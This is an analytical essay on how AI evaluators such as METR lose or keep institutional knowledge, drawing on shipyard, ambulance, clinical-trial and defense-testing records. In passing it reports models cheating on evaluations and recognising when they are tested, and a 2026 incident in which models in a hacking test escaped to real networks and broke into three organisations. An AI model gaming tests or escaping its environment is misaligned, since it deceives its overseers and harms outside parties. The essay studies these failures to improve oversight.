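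Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo ship of the Second World War. They found that experience faded very quickly, by 15 to 25 percent a month according to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay that quotes César Hidalgo's book *The Infinite Alphabet* (2025). Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, whose production rate varied a great deal, and estimated a loss of about 4 percent a month.

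Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-examined the shipyards using data from the National Archives and found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had. Hidalgo puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6 percent a month, but Thompson writes in the paper's summary that the true rate may well be zero.

| Estimate | Lost each month | Left after 6 idle months | Left after 12 idle months |
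|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, high | 25% | 18% | 3% |
| Shipyards, Argote and colleagues, low | 15% | 38% | 14% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, high | 6% | 69% | 48% |
| L-1011, Benkard | 4% | 78% | 61% |
| Shipyards, Thompson, low | 3% | 83% | 69% |
| Shipyards, if Thompson's zero is right | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The share of the original stock left after an idle period is λ raised to the number of idle months. If λ is 0.96, six idle months leave 0.96⁶, or 78 percent, compared with 18 percent if λ is 0.75.

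The value of λ also limits how much experience an organization can build up, even if it never stops working. If it does the same amount of work q each month, its stock levels off at q/(1 − λ), where each month's new experience just replaces what fades. That is 25 months' worth of work with λ = 0.96, but only four with λ = 0.75. An evaluator that kept only 75 percent a month would therefore have little more to draw on than its last few projects, even after ten years in business.

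These rates come from manufacturing, so they illustrate the general pattern but don't estimate how much an AI evaluator forgets. An evaluator may also have been idle for less time than its reports suggest. The list in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has a seven-month gap between its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in June 2026. But during that gap METR published time horizons for eight other models, from Claude Opus 4.5 in December to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, so its staff had plenty of practice at running the tests and reading transcripts.

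### Reasons to doubt fast forgetting

Thompson's records were detailed enough to account for changes in what each yard built. A yard that switches to an unfamiliar type of ship needs more hours for a while, and a researcher who doesn't know about the switch may mistake the extra hours for forgetting.

Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes a similar objection to the L-1011 result from three economists. Two of them, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, had analyzed aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. With Morris Kleiner, they compared the L-1011 with that company's MD-80 and looked at costs around strikes. During a strike, production workers stay away and may lose some skill, but supervisors and managers take their places and keep practicing. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes and soon returned to normal. This is consistent with some forgetting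 by individual workers, but it suggests that the organization as a whole forgot little.

The three also modeled production costs directly, adding parts shortages, strikes and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may demand parts for them from the manufacturer's unfinished planes. The model closely matched the MD-80's costs, including a period when they rose with output, without assuming organizational forgetting. The evidence on the L-1011 is weaker because the economists had to use a substitute for data on Lockheed's parts shortages. They still think that organizations forget, but that earlier researchers exaggerated how much. The strikes they studied also cannot show what happens when managers leave as well.

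Anyone judging an AI evaluator from outside could make the mistake that Kleiner and colleagues describe. If an evaluator's report on one model is thinner than its report on the last, the staff may have lost some skill, or they may have forgotten nothing but had less time or poorer access to the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers had only days with a model before its release, down from weeks. They often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits.

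Evaluation is more like consulting than shipbuilding, because each client brings a different problem and most of the work is judgment. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found that the firm lost virtually none of its knowledge and learned faster as its experience grew. This is encouraging for evaluators, but the study covers only one firm, and the principles of building design change much more slowly than AI models do.

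Some skills fade faster than others, even within one person. *Forgetting and the Learning Curve* (Bailey, 1989) reports a laboratory experiment in which paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning to assemble and take apart a mechanical device, then repeated the work up to 114 days later. Of the 35 volunteers, 31 produced usable data. The results suggested that people may forget much of a procedure, such as operating a computer, but almost nothing of a task that requires continuous control, such as riding a bicycle. How much they forgot depended on how much they had learned and how long they had been away, rather than on how quickly they had learned it.

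Setting up access to a new model is clearly a procedure. Someone who has not done it for four months may well forget a step, though a good script or checklist would help. Judging whether a model has cheated is harder to classify, and experiments on mechanical assembly can't show how long that ability lasts.

Knowledge can also lose value while people still remember it. The shipyards' product stayed much the same, but the models an evaluator tests change every few months. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models were cheating more and learning to recognize when someone was testing them. Even a reviewer who remembers everything therefore needs new practice. In the formula, a low λ can mean either that people have forgotten old work or that it no longer helps. Better records help people remember, but they do little for knowledge that is out of date.

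### Staff turnover

An organization can lose years of experience when an employee leaves. Contract research organizations (CROs), which run clinical trials, would be a good place to measure this loss. Their monitors visit hospitals and check the trial data against patients' records. Over time, a monitor learns which hospital enters results late and which coordinator tends to misread the protocol. A replacement gets the visit reports but has to learn much of the rest from scratch.

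The clinical trials industry has long complained about turnover among monitors. Good public evidence on how a change of monitor affects data quality is hard to find, so the case for a large effect rests mostly on plausibility. A convincing study would compare error rates at the same hospitals before and after a change. It would also have to allow for the possibility that disorganized hospitals drive monitors away, so that errors cause turnover as well as result from it.

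Evidence from ambulance companies is firmer, because researchers can link each emergency to the paramedics who handled it. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) studied ambulance runs for injured patients in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They found that turnover, in which new paramedics replaced experienced ones, contributed twice as much to companies' forgetting as the fading of paramedics' skills.

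Earlier studies could not make this comparison. Researchers who had only company totals had to treat the experience of people who had left as equal to that of people who stayed. David and Brachet used three separate quantities instead:

- λ, the share of their own experience that people who stay retain from one period to the next
- γ, the share of former employees' experience that the company retains, perhaps through routines they helped to create
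- μ, the value of a newcomer's recent work compared with a veteran's

If newcomers learn as much from their recent work as veterans do, μ is 1. Turnover then causes a share (λ − γ)/(1 − γ) of the forgetting, and fading skills cause the remaining (1 − λ)/(1 − γ). With λ = 0.96 and γ = 0.88, turnover accounts for 8 percentage points of the loss and fading skills for 4, which matches the two-to-one ratio that David and Brachet found. These values of λ and γ only illustrate the arithmetic.

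A manager who knows which cause is larger can choose between remedies that sometimes conflict. Better pay and flexible schedules help keep people, while strict schedules with few long breaks help keep them in practice. Similarly, an evaluator that lets staff spend months on their own research may persuade them to stay, but it gives them less practice at testing new models.

The ambulance result does not apply directly to AI evaluation. An ambulance company has to send whichever crew is close and available, while an evaluator can give a difficult job to its most experienced person. This makes better use of what the organization knows, but it may also leave one person with most of the knowledge about a particular kind of test. In a team of a few people, losing that person could do far more damage than the average effect across many paramedics.

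David and Brachet also point out that technological change makes turnover less harmful, because new technology would have made some of the departing workers' experience obsolete anyway. An evaluator in 2026 may therefore lose little when someone who knows only the models of 2023 leaves, but would lose more if that person had tested the last two models. Poor records make both kinds of forgetting worse, because the people who stay can't refresh their memories and newcomers can't look up what their predecessors knew.

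People who leave an evaluator often stay in the field. Chan was still explaining the difficulties of testing to journalists after leaving METR. New hires can also bring knowledge in. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced that Tom Cunningham, a senior economist who had most recently worked as a data scientist at OpenAI, had joined its capabilities team. So the field probably loses less knowledge than any one organization in it. But a developer signs its contract with one organization, and a former employee may not be allowed to see the new model or discuss the old one.

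### Too few people for too many models

METR says its capacity is limited, so it may measure a model some time after release or not at all. In May 2026, it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon. METR tends to prioritize evaluations that will inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI, though it sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity.

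Skipping a model leaves a gap in what the staff know as well as in the public record, and it lowers q in the learning formula. Whoever tests the company's next model has to work out which of its behaviors are new and which appeared in the version nobody examined. Skipping probably does little harm if the two versions are similar. It would do more if the skipped model was the first to use a new way of cheating, because staff would then first encounter the problem under the time pressure of a later evaluation.

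"Capacity" could mean people, money or computing power, and METR has needed more of each as its plans have grown. In late 2025 it had three main lines of work: assessing risk across the whole industry, measuring capabilities, and studying how well automated monitors catch bad behavior. METR said each could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 and asked for donations. Over three months in late 2025, it also evaluated models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, and ran a study of how much AI speeds up programmers, with around 40 participants. Some of this work helps with evaluation. For example, people who build longer test tasks learn a lot about how tasks go wrong. But it also takes up time that the same experienced staff could spend on evaluations.

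More money would not produce experienced staff immediately. METR checks new hires' backgrounds and references, then trains them individually in confidentiality, including practice at answering awkward questions. New staff also need to work on real evaluations, and experienced colleagues need time to teach them, which is hard to find when a model's release is a few days away. If testing windows keep shrinking, an evaluator may test more models while its newer staff learn less from each one.

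Some kinds of practice have also become expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal said, the company would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A small evaluator that cannot afford this gets no experience running the test.

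### Confidentiality between colleagues

Confidentiality rules can also keep staff from learning from their colleagues' work. METR's rules, which it described publicly in February 2026, sort information into six levels, from public to restricted even within METR. The most restricted end includes what an unreleased model can do, when METR is testing it and which company made it. Only the researchers directly involved have this information. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is, and call its maker the "playful-panda lab".

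The restrictions extend to METR's computer systems. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its code that only the people working on that evaluation can open. Only they can send requests to the model or read its output, and METR's evaluation platform shows researchers transcripts only from models they have permission to use.

METR has good reasons for its rules, which reduce the chance that someone will reveal a secret in conversation and limit the damage if an intruder gets into its systems or an employee is untrustworthy. A developer that feared leaks might refuse to provide an unreleased model at all, and METR's staff would learn nothing from it. METR may therefore have to accept some loss of learning between projects to get access in the first place.

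Suppose METR is testing models from two companies at once. One team notices that an interface cuts off long answers without warning, which makes the model look weaker than it is, and fixes the problem in its secret copy of the code. The other team runs into the same fault but cannot see the fix. The first team could describe the fault in general terms or move the fix into the shared code, but it would first have to check, in the middle of a rushed evaluation, that doing so revealed nothing about an unreleased product.

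Skill at reading transcripts is even harder to share. The best way to teach colleagues to recognize a model's new way of cheating is to show them examples, but colleagues outside the evaluation are not allowed to see any. The rules also limit who can give a second opinion. Several people at METR review each suspicious run, but for an unreleased model, all of them must be in the group with access.

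The learning formula shows how much experience teams could lose access to if they were completely separated. Suppose an evaluator does ten units of work a month and keeps 96 percent of its experience from one month to the next. If everyone learns from all the work, their shared experience levels off at 250 units. If two teams split the work evenly and share nothing, each team's experience levels off at 125. The organization does the same amount of work and forgets no faster, but neither team can draw on more than half of the organization's experience. Departures also do more damage when the teams are separated, because fewer of the people who remain know what the departing person knew.

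METR's teams are only partly separate. Its methods, test tasks and infrastructure are available more widely inside the organization, and it eventually publishes much of this work. The core team can use the shared code for analyzing results. Once a developer releases a model, any staff member can try the public version and see much of its behavior firsthand. The lessons that stay within one team are mostly those that depend on private information, such as transcripts from an unreleased checkpoint or what a developer said about the model's training.

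To learn from confidentiality mistakes, METR logs slips and near misses, reviews them afterwards, and encourages staff to report possible lapses. A log of testing mistakes, run the same way, could carry lessons from one evaluation to the next if someone first removed whatever identified the model. This would take some of an experienced person's time, which is scarce at METR.

### What an evaluator learns from many developers

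An evaluator with many clients can also gather knowledge, which is the best argument against the hypothesis that contracting out scatters it. METR compared rival companies' models from its first model evaluation report, in March 2023, which covered both GPT-4 and Claude. It has since tested models from DeepSeek, Google, xAI, Moonshot and Alibaba's Qwen team, some of them without the developer's involvement.

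This breadth helped with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR relied on data from many companies' models both to find that the model cheated unusually often and to establish the long-term trend it fell back on. METR's original analysis of that trend covered models released from 2019 to March 2025, and found that steady exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates toward infinity. A company with data only on its own models would have had fewer data points, and could more easily have mistaken a quirk of its training methods for a general pattern.

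Developers could do some of this themselves by testing their rivals' public models. But they have less reason than an outside evaluator to use the same tasks and treat cheating the same way for every company, and they cannot test models their rivals have not released. An evaluator with access to several companies' unreleased models can notice that two of them share a problem before either is released.

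An evaluator's experience with many models can also help people outside the organization. In October 2025 METR published MALT, a dataset of model behaviors that can undermine an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute has used it to test how reliably different monitors detect these behaviors. The dataset remains usable after the people who collected it leave, although it will become less useful as new kinds of cheating appear.

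Confidentiality reduces this advantage as well. If METR's staff find a problem in one company's unreleased model, they cannot simply tell another company to look for it. Even within METR, the people who tested one company's model may have no access to the other's, so there may be nobody who can notice that the two share a problem. The rules do allow the same person to test both, and that person could look harder in the right place without saying why. So spreading a few experienced people across several evaluations may preserve more knowledge than giving each developer a permanent team, though a permanent team would get to know its own developer better.

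METR also restricts what its staff say about the industry in general. They may compare two companies' models when public information supports the comparison, but outside official communication they should avoid saying, for example, that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. Someone who has seen several unreleased models is better placed than most people to know whether that is true, so saying it would reveal something about all of those models.

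## What is recorded, who keeps it, and what is lost in the handover

When experienced people leave an evaluator, or confidentiality rules keep them from talking to colleagues, written records can preserve some of what they know. This only works if someone made and kept the records and a later team has permission to read them.

A new team that wanted to repeat METR's November 2025 test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would need the records below. Practice varies, so the middle column describes what evaluators commonly publish.

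| Record | What the public usually sees | Who holds the full version |
|---|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | The model's name and the test dates | Developer |
| Harness version and settings | A description; some harnesses are open source | Evaluator |
| Prompts | Examples | Evaluator |
| Task files | A sample of the tasks | Evaluator, or the firm that built the tasks |
| Scoring rules | A summary | Evaluator |
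| Transcripts | Short extracts | Evaluator; the developer may have logs of the same requests |
| Excluded runs and the reasons | Sometimes a count and a general reason | Evaluator |
| The developer's answers about the model | A summary, sometimes with gaps | Both |

The developer controls the model, the one item that nobody can reconstruct. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes most outside evaluations so far as tests of checkpoints through an API, a connection that lets outsiders send requests to a model on the developer's computers, so the evaluator never has a copy. If the developer deletes the checkpoint, nobody can recreate it, even from good notes. The model's name may not identify which version was tested, either. METR, for example, received more than one checkpoint of the same model.

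Evaluators hold most of the other records, and they have a good reason to keep their task files private. If they published every task, the text could end up in the training data of later models, which would then do well from memory. But without those files, a developer usually can't rerun an outside test on its own, and a second evaluator needs the first one's help to do so.

The reasons for excluding runs are easy to overlook. Suppose a team had METR's checkpoint, harness, tasks and transcripts, but no record of which successes METR had judged to be cheating. The team would get a time horizon more than an hour longer than METR's and might conclude that METR had made a mistake. METR's published figures explain the difference, but the team would have to read the transcripts of the 14 runs to check METR's judgment of them.

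Little is publicly known about what evaluation contracts require when the work ends. Commercial confidentiality agreements often require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material on request. If evaluation contracts contain the same clause, a developer could ask an evaluator to delete the transcripts behind a published finding, and readers would have no way of knowing.

Embedded assessments could leave more of the records with the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting what evaluators take offsite, as one way to protect the developer's trade secrets. An evaluator working this way may leave with only a report and what they remember, while the logs and working notes stay on the developer's systems. They might be safer there, but the next outside team would have to ask the developer for them.

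### The trial master file

Drug regulators set rules for what is recorded in a clinical trial and who keeps it, rather than leaving this to the sponsor and its contractors. *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) requires the sponsor and the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at a hospital or clinic, to each keep a trial master file. The file must at all times contain the documents an inspector would need to verify how the trial was run and the quality of its data. National authorities can demand direct access to it. The two files may differ because the sponsor and the investigator have different responsibilities.

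The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) lists in detail the records that clinical trial staff should keep. It is the European edition of an international standard that regulators and drug companies agreed on. Most of the records a team would need to repeat an AI evaluation have a rough counterpart in the guideline.

| AI evaluation | Clinical trial |
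|---|---|
| Exact checkpoint | Samples of the drug, and certificates of analysis for the batches shipped |
| Harness version | Proof that the trial's computer systems work as intended, with a record of changes |
| Prompts and task files | The signed protocol and every amendment to it |
| Scoring rules | The statistical analysis plan and the analysis programs |
| Transcripts | Source records, such as hospital charts |
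| Excluded runs and the reasons | Exclusion criteria set in advance, and the reason for each exclusion |
| The developer's answers about the model | The investigator's brochure, which summarizes what the sponsor knows about the drug |

The rules on exclusions are much stricter than in AI. The sponsor should define in advance which participants an analysis will leave out, and document the reason for excluding any person or single data point. If staff correct a figure, they should keep the original entry legible and record who changed it and, where necessary, why. METR could not have listed every kind of cheating before it saw the model, so an evaluator could not follow the first rule exactly. It could follow the others by keeping a log with one line for each reclassified run.

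Under the guideline, sponsors and investigators should keep a record of where their essential records are. The investigator should also tell the sponsor who is looking after the records, for example when a clinic closes or the investigator moves away. Minutes and letters count as essential if they concern important decisions about how to run the trial. In METR's 2025 evaluation, the equivalent would be notes of the discussions in which staff decided to leave most of the question of sabotage out of scope.

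The sponsor of a clinical trial should not have exclusive control of the data that trial staff enter into its systems, because it could then alter them without anyone noticing. This is a good argument for letting AI evaluators keep their own transcripts. If the only copy is on the developer's servers, an outsider has to trust that it is complete.

American and European rules differ greatly on how long to keep drug trial records. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sponsors and investigators must keep records for two years after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the drug. If the FDA never approves it, they must keep them for two years after the investigation ends, or shipments of the drug for it stop, and the FDA has been notified. In the EU, the period is at least 25 years from the end of the trial, and the Danish Medicines Agency's *Storage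 and filing of essential documents (Trial Master File)* adds that the archive must remain complete and legible throughout. Few AI evaluators are even five years old, and some would probably close before a 25-year record-keeping duty ended.

### Who is responsible after a transfer

Under the American rule, 21 CFR 312.52, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a CRO, but it must describe the transfer in writing. If it transfers only some, the document must describe each one, and the sponsor remains responsible for any it leaves out. The CRO must follow the regulations for the obligations it has taken on, and the FDA can act against it just as it could against a sponsor. The European guideline on the *content management and archiving of the clinical trial master file* (2024) likewise applies to CROs to the extent that they have assumed the sponsor's duties.

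The useful part of the American rule is that any task the contract for a drug trial leaves out belongs to the sponsor, so at least one party has reason to check for gaps. Two companies negotiating a contract will forget something, and in AI evaluation each could then assume that the other was dealing with it.

The international guideline goes further than the American regulation. A sponsor may hand over any of its activities but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including the reliability of the data. The sponsor should also oversee important work that the CRO subcontracts. The contract should oblige the CRO to give inspectors direct access and to keep its essential records until the legal period ends or the sponsor says it no longer needs them, whichever is later. The CRO should report incidents that might affect patients' safety or the results. The FDA has adopted the guideline, but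 only as nonbinding guidance.

These rules preserve documents, which hold only part of what people learn, and even a complete file is useful only if someone reads it. But the rules do settle in advance who must keep each record and who may see it. AI developers and evaluators still have to negotiate those terms in each contract.

### The archive that defense testers asked for

Defense testing has had no comparable discipline. In 1998 a panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended a central archive of test data in *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*. Testers could have used it to plan new tests around earlier failures and to combine results from several stages of a system's development. Another panel repeated the recommendation in 2006, in *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment*. By then the Pentagon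 was buying more systems in successive versions, so data on earlier versions had become more valuable. AI evaluators are in much the same position with successive models.

The Pentagon's operational test office eventually had a central collection of test data, but a contractor held it, so the office's staff lost access during the 2025 cuts. In 2026, 28 years after the first panel's report, the office still had no repository of its own, though GAO suggested one to lawmakers that year. It is hard to say why nobody built one earlier, but one likely reason is that an archive costs money now and mostly benefits people who will test a different system years later, while the program manager who would have to supply the data gains little and may be embarrassed by it.

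The F-35 fighter shows what can happen when a buyer does not secure rights to information at the start. GAO reported in 2014 that the Pentagon had no intellectual property strategy for the aircraft and had not established which technical data it had rights to, what other data it would need, or what that data would cost. By then the program was more than a decade old, and Lockheed Martin, the main contractor, had little competition for the work. In 2023 GAO found that military maintenance crews still lacked technical data they needed for repairs, and that the armed services depended heavily on contractors as a result.

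These data are mostly for repairing an aircraft, so the case provides little evidence about whether anyone forgot a test result. The lesson for AI is that a buyer can bargain for data most easily before it signs the first contract, when it can still choose someone else. An AI developer that has used one evaluator's private tasks for three generations of models would find it hard to switch, because a new evaluator's scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

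A developer can't simply demand the task files, because it could train its next model on them, and even an honest developer would have trouble proving that it hadn't. A trusted third party, such as a government institute, could hold a sealed copy of the tasks and release it to the next evaluator if the current one closed or its contract ended. This would keep the tasks from the developer, but it would add another organization that could leak them.

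### Ketek

Good record-keeping rules do not ensure that a warning gets through. Aventis, which later became part of Sanofi-Aventis, sponsored Study 3014, a trial of about 24,000 patients, to answer doubts about the safety of its antibiotic Ketek, including its effects on the liver. It hired PPD, a contract research organization (CRO), to help run the trial. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled more than 400 patients, the most of any doctor in the study. She had fabricated data, and later went to prison for fraud.

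Ann Marie Cisneros, who monitored the site for PPD, told a House subcommittee that she had been worried even before her visit in early 2002. Kirkman-Campbell had enrolled about one percent of the town's adults, and none had dropped out. At the site, Cisneros found problems with the consent forms. She testified that she sent a summary of her findings to PPD's head of quality assurance and copied Aventis staff. Aventis maintained that it had looked into the concerns and had not concluded that there was fraud.

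The CRO's observation therefore reached the sponsor in writing, but the FDA had to discover the fraud for itself. Aventis submitted the study in the summer of 2002, and FDA inspectors found the fabrication when they visited the practice that fall. David Ross, a former FDA reviewer, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2007 that agency managers presented the study to an outside advisory committee in January 2003 without mentioning the problems. The FDA said this was because a criminal investigation was under way. The committee recommended approval. The FDA later set Study 3014 aside and approved Ketek in 2004 on other evidence, including reports from countries where it was already on sale.

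| Who | What they knew | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| PPD's monitor | Suspicious enrollment and consent forms | A written summary to PPD and Aventis, by her account |
| Aventis | The monitor's concerns | The study's results, without a warning of fraud |
| FDA inspectors | Fabricated data at the site | Their findings, to FDA managers and criminal investigators |
| FDA managers | The inspectors' findings | The study's results, without the findings, to the advisory committee |

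The information stopped moving along this chain where someone had to decide what it amounted to, and where calling it fraud would have been expensive. Nobody forgot anything or lost a file. American regulations can allow this. A sponsor that discovers an investigator breaking the rules must promptly make the investigator comply or end the investigator's part in the trial, but the same provision requires it to notify the FDA only if it does the latter. A sponsor that interprets the violations as sloppy paperwork, which it can correct, therefore has a much lighter duty than one that interprets them as a crime.

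The records later helped congressional investigators reconstruct who had known what, and in 2007 the FDA sent Sanofi-Aventis a warning letter for failing to monitor the study properly and to ensure the investigator's compliance. An evaluator that suspected an AI developer of misreading a result could write to the developer, as Cisneros did. But there would be no equivalent of an FDA inspector to find the problem independently, and in most cases nobody with the power to demand the correspondence.

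### The July 2026 environment error

In a more recent failure, Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had apparently never written down and checked together whether a test environment had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests of hacking ability in an environment run by Irregular. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open, and models broke into the systems of three real organizations.

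Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the connection was open. Yet each had information that could have corrected the mistake. Irregular controlled the environment's network settings, while Anthropic knew what its prompt told the model and had transcripts in which models described what they could reach. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have caught the problem by reviewing transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, or by checking every route to the internet before the tests began.

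The mistaken assumption also lasted for about six months and affected tests of four different models. The earliest incident in the July account dates from April, but Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Institutional memory can carry false beliefs from one project to the next, as well as useful knowledge. Each new test that seemed to go well would have made the setup look more trustworthy.

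Anthropic eventually discovered the error from transcripts it had kept. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records. It reviewed 141,006 runs and had identified the three incidents by July 24. Without the transcripts, Anthropic might never have learned of the incidents. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its account.

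The transcripts had been available for months, however. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general only put a sample of transcripts through an automated review afterward. The three incidents in the July account involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. If a reviewer reads a random share s of the transcripts, the chance of picking at least one of the six is roughly

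1 − (1 − s)⁶

A one percent sample would include at least one of them about 6 percent of the time, and a ten percent sample about 47 percent. The real odds of finding the open connection may have been higher, since other runs could also have shown signs of it, or lower, since a reviewer would have had to recognize the signs. Irregular points out that transcripts of hacking tests are full of activity that would look alarming anywhere else.

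Even the search in July was incomplete. The AI agents used to find the relevant records missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these in August while assembling files for METR's planned investigation, and so found the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. This episode illustrates why the guideline for clinical trials asks sponsors to keep a record of where their records are. A company that can list every test with an outside partner does not have to rely on a search to find them all.

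The two companies' public accounts still do not match. Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of the three incidents. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, which several of its customers had used. The companies may be counting differently, but an outsider can't tell because the contract, the network settings and most of the transcripts are private.

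Irregular also reports that its engineers gave a fictional company a name they believed no real company used, but the name matched a real web domain that they had missed in their initial check. Irregular now wants to repeat such checks before each run, because someone can register a matching domain at any time. A written record that the name was free would not have solved this, because it could have gone out of date.

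Both companies have since changed their procedures. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly and agree on them with its customers. It also wants developers and evaluators to settle in advance how they will share transcripts after an incident. Anthropic now asks partners that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. Prompts should state what the model may and may not do, rather than make claims about the environment that could be false. Anthropic's published practices do not specify how long partners must keep their transcripts or logs.

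Under the drug rules, someone would have had to document before the trial began that the test system worked as intended. The sponsor would also have remained responsible for whatever the contract did not assign. Anthropic voluntarily took a similar position when it said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A signed form would not have sealed the network, and an engineer in a hurry can sign one without checking; Irregular says its evaluations typically have a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. But a form with a field for whether internet access was open or closed would have forced someone at each company to find out, or at least to write down a guess that the other company could challenge.

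### What the EU Code requires

Record-keeping has received less attention in AI than testing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) surveys unresolved questions from planning to mitigation but leaves out recording and reporting to keep the survey manageable. The closest thing to a trial master file in frontier AI comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

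The Code's chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A developer that signs it agrees to record how it evaluated a model, what it found, the model's architecture and safeguards, and the main decisions in its risk assessment. It must keep these records for at least ten years after it puts the model on the market, and show them to the EU's AI Office on request. The records do not have to be in one place, provided the developer can compile them when asked.

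The developer also sends the AI Office a report on each model. For every relevant evaluation, the report should include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples give a reader an idea of the test, but they would be very unlikely to include one of six runs in 141,006, so the right to ask for more matters a great deal. The developer can meet such a request only if it or its evaluator still has the transcripts.

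Charnock and colleagues note that the Code separately requires a developer that signs it to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test its model. The Code allows exceptions, for example for a model similar to one already shown to be safe. The developer's report to the AI Office should include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations permit.

None of this obliges the evaluator to keep anything. The developer signs the Code, and the ten-year rule applies to the developer's documentation. The Code best protects records like the evaluator's final report, which will probably end up in the developer's files and was already among the least likely to disappear. The evaluator's task files, scoring notes and discarded runs may never reach the developer, often because the developer shouldn't see them.

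A developer could extend the duty by contract, as drug sponsors do with CROs, and require its evaluator to keep transcripts and reasons for exclusions for the same ten years. The evaluator would need money for storage and security, and a plan for the archive in case the evaluator closes. The contract would also need a clause that stops the developer from ordering early deletion. Drug sponsors can tell a CRO that they no longer need its records, but only after the legal retention period has passed. The Code sets no such period for an AI evaluator's own records, so the contract would have to set one.

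## Comparing results across model generations

Even an evaluator that has kept every record may be unable to tell how much more capable this year's model is than last year's. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025 and, under its standard scoring, that of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours in June 2026. The second figure is about four times the first, but between the two tests METR added 73 tasks to its suite and removed 15, switched harnesses, and corrected an error in its statistics. Any of these changes could have changed a model's score even if the model had stayed the same.

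Evaluators may also put more effort into elicitation than they did a year earlier, or treat cheating differently. The developer may have hired a different evaluator, with its own tasks. Evaluators can check for the effect of such changes by running the old model on the new test, but only while the developer still offers the old model.

### Human time as a common scale

Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly, which makes results from different sets of questions hard to compare. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that benchmarks hard enough to challenge the models of later years don't exist yet, so nobody can forecast those models' scores. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), proposed rating every task by the time people need to complete it. Testers can then add harder tasks without, in principle, changing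 the scale.

The logistic curve that METR fits to its results can also take this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

As before, p is the chance of success, t is the time a human needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The left side is the log-odds of success. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by the same amount, whether the task grows from two minutes to four or from eight hours to sixteen.

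The curve also gives the horizon for 80 percent success, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 percent success has a horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes at 80 percent. Anyone comparing two models therefore has to check that both horizons use the same success rate.

METR estimates h and β separately for each model, so testing a new model doesn't change an old one's score. The models have only the tasks in common, so comparing them depends on how accurately METR knows how long each task takes a person. For most tasks, METR averages the times of the people who succeeded. For the rest, a researcher estimates the time. About 80 percent of these estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, according to METR's analysis.

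In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much such errors matter. If all the human times are wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every time horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time of the best models' time horizon changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Errors that affect all models equally cancel out when the models are compared, but errors that affect only the hardest tasks might not, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given those tasks to stronger people.

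### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026 METR released a new version of its estimates. Its task suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also updated 53 tasks, changing the definition, the human time or both. Many of the tasks it changed or removed had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or flaws that a model could easily exploit.

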